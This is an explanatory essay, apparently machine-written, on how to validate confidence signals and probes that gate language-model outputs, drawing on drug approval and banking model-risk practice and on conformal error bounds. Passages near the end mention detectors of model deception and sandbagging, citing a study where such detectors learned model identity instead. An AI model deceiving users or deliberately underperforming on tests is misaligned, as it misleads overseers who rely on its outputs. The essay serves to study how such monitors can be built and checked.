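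Sometimes the confirmatory trial contradicts the early signal. In 2014 the FDA gave accelerated approval to olaparib for certain ovarian cancers because tumours shrank in an uncontrolled study of 137 patients. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* describes the later trial, which randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy and found worse survival on olaparib. The manufacturer then withdrew the drug for that use. The procedure eventually worked, but in the meantime doctors could prescribe olaparib to patients who would have done better on chemotherapy.

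More often, the confirmation is late or weak. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier review of cancer drugs approved from 2008 to 2012, in which 67% of approvals rested on proxies. After 4.5 years on the market, 86% of those had either no known effect on survival or no demonstrated gain. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* adds that proxies also support more than half of the conversions from accelerated to full approval, so one proxy often confirms another. It proposes that the FDA use its power to require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

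Even the correlations that the standard relies on often go unreported. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined selected cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals involved 37 proposed proxies but reported a measure of association with the target for only six.

A disappointing result from a confirmation test can also be misread. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which late-stage cancer was a valid proxy for death. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting the effect on late-stage cancer but only a 37% chance of detecting the effect on deaths, which are rarer. A single trial that detects an effect on late-stage cancer but not on deaths is therefore weak evidence against the proxy. Similarly, finding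 no reduction in errors is weak evidence against a gate if it was tested on so few outputs that a real reduction could be missed.

An operator can adopt the useful part of accelerated approval by limiting a gate's use, setting an expiry date for it, and starting the confirming measurement on the first day. Delay is harder to justify than in medicine, because people can usually mark a thousand answers in a week or two, whereas survival takes years to measure. The exception is an outcome that also takes years to appear, such as a security breach caused by generated code.

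### What bank regulators ask of a model

Banks have a problem closer to an AI company's. They run many statistical models that score loans, payments and customers, and some are too complex for anyone to derive from theory. In April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 US guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

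The amount of scrutiny depends on a model's *materiality*, which combines how much business depends on it with what the bank uses it for. A bank may need to do little more than list an immaterial model and monitor it. The guidance also warns that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misuses it, and that extending a model to a new purpose may call for fresh analysis. For example, a signal that was used to order a queue may need fresh analysis if it is then used to block customers, even if its code hasn't changed.

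The guidance divides validation into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that scores card payments for fraud:

1. *Conceptual soundness* concerns the design. Reviewers examine the data, the assumptions and the choices behind the score, for instance whether the fraud cases used to build it resemble today's.
2. *Outcomes analysis* compares the score with what happened, such as how many of the flagged payments customers later reported as fraud.
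3. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the score still works as customers, products and markets change.

The first part comes closest to requiring an explanation but does not require one. Under the guidance, examining a model's theory may matter for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which show what a model responds to, or to benchmark it against other models. An unexplained signal could therefore pass as long as its outcomes were good and someone kept monitoring it.

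Benchmarking is the weaker of the two substitutes. A second X-ray classifier trained on images from the same two sources would probably have learned to recognise the hospital as well, and the close agreement between the classifiers would have been falsely reassuring. Under the guidance, banks should consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, since these can fail together. Two probes that read the same layer of a language model carry this risk too.

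Other parts of the guidance apply more directly to AI gates. Objective experts should challenge the model, and they need enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell the people affected about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model may not see the code or the data, but it should still compare the outputs with real outcomes. Most companies that rent a language model are in the same position.

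SR 26-2 has two large limits. It isn't binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A linear probe on its own looks much like the statistical models the guidance covers, but the language model it reads is outside the guidance's scope. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

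In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers part of this gap, though it isn't binding either. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.) The framework suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider factors such as whether a decision can be reversed, how much the system does on its own and how well anyone can explain it.

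Medicine has numerical thresholds, such as a correlation of 0.85, but they apply to a kind of evidence that few AI companies have collected. Any company could collect the evidence that the banking guidance describes, but under that guidance each bank decides how much is enough.

### A minimum for each use

The table below is a proposal for filling that gap and is not an established standard. It uses the idea of materiality from banking and confirmation against the target from medicine. Every use below the row for sending cases to a stronger check also needs the evidence listed in that row.

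| Use | Evidence before the gate starts | Explanation | Conditions while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a review queue | Finds bad cases sooner than the current order does, on past cases | Not needed | Reviewers reach every case by a deadline |
| Choosing among candidates | Beats a plain vote or a random choice on each main type of task | Not needed | Operators keep comparing it with the simpler method |
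| Sending cases to a stronger check | Both error rates, and the share of bad outputs, measured on marked cases from the intended use | Not needed | Reviewers also check a random sample of unflagged cases |
| Blocking | Error rates for each main group of users and topics, and a cost ratio that favours blocking | Enough to rule out the most likely shortcuts | Users can appeal, and reviewers read a random sample of blocked outputs |
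| Releasing with no other check | A cautious upper limit on the share of bad outputs missed, tests under the changes operators expect, and a review by people who didn't build the gate | Specific enough to predict where the signal will miss, or else release only in tested conditions | A random sample still gets the full check, and release stops after a model change until operators repeat the tests |

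Uses further down the table require more explanation because a track record covers only cases like those already tested. If the signal scores a new kind of case wrongly in a review queue, a person still reads the output and can see the mistake, but if outputs are released unchecked, the error goes straight to the user. The last row allows release without an explanation in tested conditions, which partly accommodates the view that a track record can be enough. However, operators need some way to recognise when a case falls outside those conditions.

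If an error can't be undone, the operators should require the evidence from the next row down. Using a signal to pick which of five commands an agent will run on a live database counts as choosing among candidates, but if one of those commands could delete the records, showing that the signal beats a random choice is far from enough evidence.

Suppose the hospital's 1,000 marked answers came from trivia questions. The hospital could then rely on the signal only to order a pharmacist's review queue, where the pharmacist would soon see whether it helped. After marking answers to a good sample of its doctors' own questions, the hospital could also use the signal to choose which answers the pharmacist must check before a doctor sees them. To release answers without a pharmacist's review, the hospital would also need a second check, such as comparing each answer with a drug database, to catch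 the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

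## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

At a threshold of 0.5, the hospital's gate shows 770 of the 1,000 marked answers, and 6.5% of those 770 are wrong. The operators might want fewer errors, or accept more errors to show more answers. They can compare these options by calculating coverage and selective risk at each possible threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the calculation gives these results.

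| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 20 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 770 | 50 | 77% | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 880 | 105 | 88% | 11.9% |
| No gate | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% |

The hospital samples ten answers per question, so at a threshold of 0 the gate shows an answer only if all ten samples have the same meaning. At 0.5, one sample may differ. At 0.7, the samples may split in any way between two meanings.

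The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. If the signal is useful, the error rate falls as the gate shows fewer answers, whereas with a random signal it would stay flat at about 20%. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, but a gate operates at a single point on the curve, and the error rate there can be high even when the area is small.

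The hospital's curve stops at an error rate of 4%. Entropy can't go below 0, so the operators have no stricter threshold to try and can't reach 1% with this signal.

A gate can also meet a selective-risk target too easily, by withholding nearly every answer. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies gates that must also answer a minimum share of questions. Operators should set both the risk target and the minimum share before they look at the curve.

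### Why the observed error rate is too hopeful

Choosing the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate is within the target can let through too many errors, because the observed rate depends partly on luck. Suppose the target is 1%, and some threshold lets through 500 marked answers, 5 of them wrong. The observed rate is exactly 1%, but a gate with a true error rate slightly above 1% could easily have produced the same result.

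To allow for luck, operators can look for the error rate $p$ at which 5 or fewer errors in 500 would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{500}{i}p^i(1-p)^{500-i}=0.05.$$

The solution is about 2.1%, which is the Clopper-Pearson 95% upper bound. If the true error rate were any higher, a result this good would happen less than one time in 20. The 500 answers therefore support a claim that the error rate is under 2.1%, which is twice the target.

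Searching for a threshold makes the problem worse, because the threshold that looks best often does so partly by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated the obvious rule with 200 calibration cases and a target of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The rule also exceeded its target in 34% to 52% of trials on real data with a detector of AI-generated images.

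In the simulations, using an exact bound that accounted for the number of thresholds always kept the error rate within the target, but it reduced coverage. When 10% of cases were errors and the target was 5%, coverage fell from 85% to under 1%. With a target of 10%, coverage was 55%. The obvious rule's extra coverage came largely from ignoring the uncertainty in a sample of 200 cases.

### How many cases a claim needs

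The calculation is simplest when there are no errors at all. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance that $n$ outputs in a row are all right is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\alpha$, operators need this chance to be at most 5% when $p=\alpha$:

$$(1-\alpha)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

To claim an error rate under 1%, the operators need 299 outputs without an error, since 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1. In general, $n$ outputs without an error support a claim that the error rate is under about $3/n$.

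If the operators compare 20 thresholds on the same data, they have 20 chances to be misled. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% equally among the thresholds, leaving 0.25% for each, so the chance of any false claim stays at most 5%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0025 in the formula doubles the requirement.

| Claim about the error rate | Cases without an error, one threshold | Cases without an error, 20 thresholds |
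|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 57 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 117 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 597 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

If one error turns up, the number of cases required rises from 299 to 473. Only outputs that pass the gate count towards these numbers, so if the gate passes 77% of outputs, about 389 answers must be marked to yield 299. The number of cases grows tenfold each time the target error rate falls by a factor of ten, so claims of error rates far below 0.1% quickly become impractical to test this way.

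### When bad cases are rare

The same formula applies to the share of bad cases that a gate misses, though bad cases are often much harder to collect. Suppose a company knows of ten cases in which its model deceived a user, and its gate catches all ten. Solving $(1-p)^{10}=0.05$ gives $p=0.26$, so the gate might still miss 26% of such cases. To claim a miss rate under 5%, the company would need 59 known cases and a gate that caught every one.

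In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They used only one to ten positive examples (spam emails or dishonest answers), but 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers as negatives. For the five best types of probe, using this many negatives instead of matching the number of positives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, the extra negatives raised the share caught by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 points for dishonest answers.

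That finding is about training. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the probes on sets that were half positive, which took many more labelled positives than training did. A company with only ten known deceptions could train a probe in the same way, but it couldn't show how often the probe misses a deception. If it trained on all ten, it would have none left for a test.

Synthetic examples don't solve this. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. But some of the generated messages were nearly identical, and the formula requires independent cases of the kind the gate will screen. The company would learn little about a different deception from fifty variations on the same one.

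Good cases are usually plentiful, so operators can bound the false positive rate even when they can't bound the miss rate. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, do this using only questions that the model answers correctly. For a single signal, they count how many of the $n$ good cases score at least as high as the new one. If that number is $k$, the new case gets

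$$q=\frac{1+k}{1+n}.$$

If only nine of 999 good cases equal or exceed an output's signal value, that output gets a p-value of (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. Flagging outputs with p-values at or below 0.01 gives a false positive rate of about 1%. The full method combines several signals and tightens the limits to allow for that. But a random number used as the signal would also give 1% false positives, and would catch only 1% of the bad cases.

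### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the exact bound and the correction for multiple thresholds into a general procedure. For a gate, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration set.
2. For each threshold, suppose that its true selective risk is above the target $\alpha$.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. With $k$ errors among $m$ outputs shown, this *p-value* is the probability that a binomial variable with $m$ trials and success rate $\alpha$ is at most $k$.
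4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number of thresholds.
5. Use any threshold that remains, normally the one with the highest coverage.

If the permitted chance of a mistake is $\delta$, every threshold the procedure keeps has a true risk of at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The procedure may find no usable threshold.

Step 4 can use *fixed sequence testing* instead of the Bonferroni correction. This method tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole 5%, because a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one tested passes.

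Suppose the hospital wants a selective risk of at most 8% and tests thresholds from strict to lenient. A threshold of 0 gives 20 errors in 500 answers and a p-value below 0.001, so it passes. A threshold of 0.5 gives 50 errors in 770 and a p-value of about 0.07, so it fails. The hospital must therefore use 0 and show 50% of answers instead of 77%, although the observed error rate at 0.5 was only 6.5%. If it marked another 1,000 answers and found the same proportions, the p-value at 0.5 would fall to about 0.015 and that threshold would pass.

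The sequence can also stop too soon, because a very strict threshold lets few cases through and may fail for lack of data before the procedure reaches a threshold that would have passed. This happened in one experiment in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which applied Learn then Test to language models choosing among fixed options. To avoid such failures in their image-recognition example, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that let through fewer than 25 calibration images.

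Saeed and colleagues usually couldn't certify any threshold at a target error rate of 5% when they calibrated on familiar data alone. Only 60 to 350 calibration cases passed each candidate threshold, so certification required an observed error rate below about 2% to 3%. When no threshold could be certified, the gates withheld everything, so their lack of errors is poor evidence that they were safe.

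### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler calculation with a weaker guarantee. It limits the average *loss*, a number for how bad each outcome was, and requires that a stricter gate never increase the loss on any case. Selective risk doesn't meet this condition, because a stricter gate may remove right answers faster than wrong ones. The share of all answers that are both wrong and shown does meet it, as does the share of bad cases that the gate misses.

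To control the first of these, the hospital would take the following steps:

1. Give each of the $n$ calibration answers a loss of 1 if the gate would show it and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise.
2. At each threshold, add up the losses to get $k$, the number of wrong answers shown.
3. Add one imaginary answer with the worst possible loss, which makes the average $(k+1)/(n+1)$.
4. Use the most lenient threshold at which this average is at most $\alpha$.

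For a loss with a maximum of $B$ and an observed average of $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ at threshold $\lambda$, the condition is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Suppose the hospital wants at most 5% of all answers to be both wrong and shown. At a threshold of 0.5, the observed share is 50/1,000, or 5%, but the corrected figure is 51/1,001, or 5.09%, which exceeds the limit. At a threshold of 0, the corrected figure is 2.1%, so the hospital would use that threshold.

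The proof assumes only that the next answer is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ answers. If the operators could see all of them, they could choose a threshold with an average loss of at most $\alpha$, and the next answer's expected loss would also be at most $\alpha$. They can't see the next answer, so they assume its loss is as large as possible. This can only make the threshold stricter, which can't increase the loss.

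The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operators might have drawn. Suppose the company with ten known deceptions sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. A new deception is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lowest and getting through. That makes the average miss rate 9.1%. But about 1 in 20 such calibration sets would give a threshold that misses more than 26% of deceptions, and the company can't know whether it drew one of them.

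For the same reason, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that an observed error rate above the target doesn't contradict the guarantee. Working with images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of each growth's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably went over 10%. An operator has only one calibration set, so Learn then Test is the better choice where a gate releases outputs with no other check, because it limits the chance that this set yields a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target.

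### The assumption behind both guarantees

Neither method requires an explanation of why the signal works, but both require new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Conformal risk control assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the hospital's users were doctors, calibrating on trivia questions would violate both assumptions, because the doctors' questions would come from a different source.

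Zhou and Wang tested what happens when the assumption fails by simulating six groups of cases with different error rates and scores. They set the target at 10% and allowed the exact bound to fail in 10% of trials. The bound never failed in 100 trials when all six groups appeared in both the calibration and the test data, but it failed in 27 when they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three.

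For the detector of AI-generated images, failure depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from the calibration set. With a target of 20%, the error rate never exceeded the target when the test images came from at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the target in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. The bound's margin of error covers bad luck in sampling, but these failures came from generators missing from the calibration set.

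The order of cases can also affect the error rate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged test questions by difficulty, so that a gate could face many hard ones in a row. On one such stream of school mathematics problems, conformal risk control had an error rate of 14.6% against a target of 5%. A real service can face a similar run of hard questions when a school sets an exam or a new drug comes on the market.

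One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each known group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on science questions after increasing the share of hard ones. With a single threshold, a Qwen model's error rate averaged 9.9%, just under the 10% target, but exceeded the target in nearly half of the trials. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions controlled the error rate within each group for two of the three models.

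Separate thresholds need more data. If the operators set independent 95% bounds for ten groups, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 40%, so they must also correct for the number of groups. They also can't set a separate threshold for a group they have never seen. Zhou and Wang applied the strictest group's threshold to every group, which cut failures on unseen groups from 27% to 1% but reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

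### What reweighting can repair

If operators know how the mix of cases will change, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by its kind's share of cases in use divided by that kind's share of the calibration set. Suppose the hospital has marked 800 trivia answers and 200 medical ones, but expects 20% trivia and 80% medical questions. Each trivia answer gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each medical answer gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the gate shows a wrong answer to 5% of trivia questions and 20% of medical ones, the unweighted average is 8%, but the hospital should expect the weighted average of 17%.

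In conformal risk control, the weights $w(x_i)$ multiply the losses $L_i$, and the imaginary worst case gets the weight of the new question $x$:

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)L_i(\lambda)+w(x)B}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha.$$

The correction makes the data less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common estimate of the effective number of cases, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the hospital this is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308, so its 1,000 marked answers are about as informative as 308 from the right mix. Large weights make this loss worse. Operators can cap them, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping generally biases the estimate.

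Reweighting works only if nothing but the mix of questions has changed. If a new version of the model answers the same medical questions differently, or a treatment guideline changes which answer is right, the old marks are wrong and reweighting cannot correct them. It also cannot help with questions in Spanish if the calibration set has none.

The weights are often uncertain. Operators can estimate them without marking the new answers, by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, but mistakes in the weights then affect the error rate. Liu and colleagues, who studied gates with a minimum coverage, proved that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, no procedure can certify both the error rate and the coverage in every possible case, however much data it has. When they calibrated a gate on questions about Wikipedia articles for use on news articles, their method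 couldn't certify any threshold.

Operators who can't estimate weights can still calculate a worst case, though it is rarely low enough to be reassuring. According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the share of outputs that are both wrong and shown can rise by no more than the *total variation distance*, which measures how much the distributions of old and new cases differ. If unfamiliar questions replace 10% of the traffic, that distance is at most 0.1, so a share of 5% could rise to at most 15%.

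The choice of signal can also matter more than the procedure. Saeed and colleagues certified two signals for the same small model by the same method, with a target error rate of 10%, and then ran 27 tests on shifted data. The error rate exceeded the target in 15 tests when the signal was the model's highest option probability, and in 5 when it was a score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options. This is probably because a probability of 0.6 means something different with 4 options than with 77. No bound calculated on the original data could have shown which signal would exceed the target less often on shifted data.

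### Confidently wrong answers

Even with unlimited data from the right source, a signal may be unable to reach the target. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, on 1,000 trivia, 1,000 biomedical and 1,000 medical questions. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and chose thresholds on 15% of the questions.

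Many of a Qwen model's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. Semantic entropy is known to miss errors that a model repeats, and these errors produce a *risk floor*, an error rate that no threshold can get below, like the hospital's 4%. On the biomedical questions, no signal based on entropy could bring a Mistral model's error rate below 15% unless the model answered very few questions. When Phillips and colleagues set stricter targets, the actual error rate stayed well above them.

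Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that on questions that invite common misconceptions, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that honest refusals also have low entropy if the model replies "I don't know" every time.

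Phillips and colleagues tried to lower the floor by adding a probe, trained on marked answers, that predicts whether an answer is correct. They measured how far the actual error rate was from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. The table shows the results on trivia, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, with probe | Average gap, entropy alone | Average gap, with probe |
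|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The probe reduced the average gap, but nearly all of the reduction came from Gemma. With the probe, AUROC and the gap both rose for Qwen and both fell for Ministral, so operators who chose between these signals by AUROC would have picked the one with the larger gap for both models. On the biomedical questions, the probe brought the error rate closer to the target for Gemma and Ministral and moved it further away for Llama and Qwen.

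Some of these gaps arose because Phillips and colleagues set thresholds using the obvious rule on 150 calibration questions, without an upper bound on the error rate. Even if a gate had shown all 150 answers without an error, the data would have supported only a claim that the error rate was under 2%. A proper bound would have prevented many of the overruns, mostly by withholding more answers, but it couldn't have separated right answers from wrong ones when both scored zero.

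### Confident code that fails

The problem is easier to see in code, because tests can show whether a program works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much weaker than the best current ones. They computed 17 signals from the generated programs, including entropy, token probabilities and agreement between samples. On two sets of short programming tasks, the best signal for each model had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no signal was best in every case.

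On one of those sets, keeping only the most confident 10% of CodeLlama's programs raised the share that passed the tests from 46% to 66%. Doing the same with OpenCoder's programs left its share at 71%.

The results were much worse on the library-based tasks in BigCodeBench. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of the tasks and QwenCoder 8.2%, so a random tenth of each model's programs (114) would have included about seven and nine working programs, respectively. The most confident tenth included none for either model. Failing programs had a higher average token confidence than working ones (0.956 against 0.943 for CodeLlama). A stricter threshold therefore made the gate worse, and Learn then Test, which starts from the strictest threshold, would have stopped immediately.

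Converting confidence into a probability of success didn't help either. On the shorter tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang used marked programs to rescale CodeLlama's confidence, which cut its average squared error from 0.459 to 0.248. But 46% of those programs passed, and predicting 46% for every program gives the same error (0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248). The rescaled scores were right on average but barely distinguished programs that would work from those that wouldn't.

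## Checking what the signal is really tracking

A bound on the error rate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and operators can better judge whether they do if they know what the signal responds to. They can start, before collecting new data, by listing everything besides the target that differs between the good and bad cases they already have. For the X-ray classifier, that difference was the hospital. For a language model, the most likely candidates are the answer's length, format and topic, the model that wrote it and the difficulty of the question. A signal could have a good track record because it tracks any of these, and four checks can help rule them out.

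### Comparing the signal with trivial predictors

The easiest check is to see how well rival causes, such as length and topic, predict the target on their own. Operators compute the AUROC of each one on the answers they have already marked, then test whether adding the signal improves the prediction.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to ReDeEP, a leading detector of hallucinations (claims that a model makes up). ReDeEP uses a model's internal workings to estimate whether an answer came from the documents in the prompt or from the model's training. It had done well on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked for hallucinations. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from data in JSON format.

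Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test set, compared with 52 of the 150 answers to questions and 51 of the 150 summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 outputs with hallucinations (54%) and passes 197 of the 224 without them (88%). For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, which here is 0.71. The two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75.

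Within each task, the first version did much worse, scoring 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, which is worse than guessing. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. A simple probe could also detect from the activations whether the prompt contained JSON, with an AUROC of 1.0, so detectors that read activations could easily use the shortcut. Ordinary linear probes for hallucinations scored 0.80 on the combined data and 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. The activations seem to contain some information about hallucinations, but less than the combined score suggests.

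Operators should also nearly always test whether the signal is only tracking answer length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two other features raised this only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. But even when length predicts errors, a signal may not be tracking length. In one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of answers to 85% among the longest, yet the uncertainty scores showed no recurring dependence on length. Operators can check whether their signal is only tracking length by computing its AUROC among answers of similar length.

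A detector can learn to recognise which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive texts when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. They could also distinguish between honest texts by different models. Operators can run the same kind of placebo test by training a detector on two groups that differ in the rival cause (here, authorship) but not in the target (deception). If the detector separates the groups well, its success on the real task is only weak evidence that it tracks the target.

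Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, set a strict standard by requiring signals to improve on predictions made before a model began reasoning. Using only information such as a mathematics problem's topic, difficulty rating and length, Bulut predicted whether two small models would solve it with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The signals therefore failed the test Bulut had set in advance, which required the interval to exclude zero.

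The final test had only 17 problems, so this doesn't show that the signals are useless. The same rule still makes sense for a launch, because the operators are the ones claiming that the signal adds something. If the interval includes zero, they should stop and either mark more answers or use the trivial predictor, which takes fewer resources and is easier to understand.

### Ranking answers to the same question

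Difficulty is harder to measure than length, but operators can hold it constant by comparing answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A signal gives 0.2 to every answer to the easy question and 0.9 to every answer to the hard one, with high values meant to indicate errors. The ten wrong answers and ten right ones make 100 pairs:

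- In 81 pairs, the wrong answer is to the hard question and the right answer is to the easy one, so the signal ranks them correctly.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the signal ranks them incorrectly.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question. Their scores tie, and each tie counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the signal can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on either question. Within each question its AUROC is exactly 0.5. In general,

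$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda A_{\text{same}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{different}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, and the two $A$ terms are the shares of same-question and different-question pairs that the signal ranks correctly. Here $\lambda$ is 0.18, but in real test sets it is usually close to zero because there are so many questions. If the test set has one answer per question, $\lambda$ is exactly zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no information about how the signal ranks answers to the same question.

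*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of ranking for five models on mathematics and science questions. Its best signal was the average gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that reads activations from the first four tokens of a solution and tested it on 256 attempts at each problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that attempt the same task repeatedly. For comparison, it scored each run only by how often its task fails.

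| Study | Signal | Pooled AUROC | Same-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Gap in log-probability | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Bulut | Probe on the first four tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | The task's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |

To run this check, operators need about ten or more answers to each question, marked right or wrong. They keep only the questions with both right and wrong answers, compute the signal's AUROC for each question and average the results.

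Whether a result near 0.5 should stop a launch depends on how the signal will be used. Semantic entropy gives one number per question, so it can't rank answers to the same question. The hospital can still use it to withhold answers to questions the model is likely to get wrong, but not to choose the best of ten answers. If a signal will be used to choose among answers, the launch should stop if the interval for the same-question AUROC includes 0.5.

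Interrupting an agent partway through a task requires a much more accurate signal. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only at a same-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Monitors that had seen only the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55. Giving some tasks more attempts than others was a better use of the budget than stopping runs.

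Zhou and colleagues found that confidence early in an answer indicates how hard the question is, while the weaker signal of whether that answer is right is concentrated near the end. Their method therefore uses confidence over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample, and confidence over the last 500 to weight the votes. It reached 79.5% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 256 answers, which reached 78.7%.

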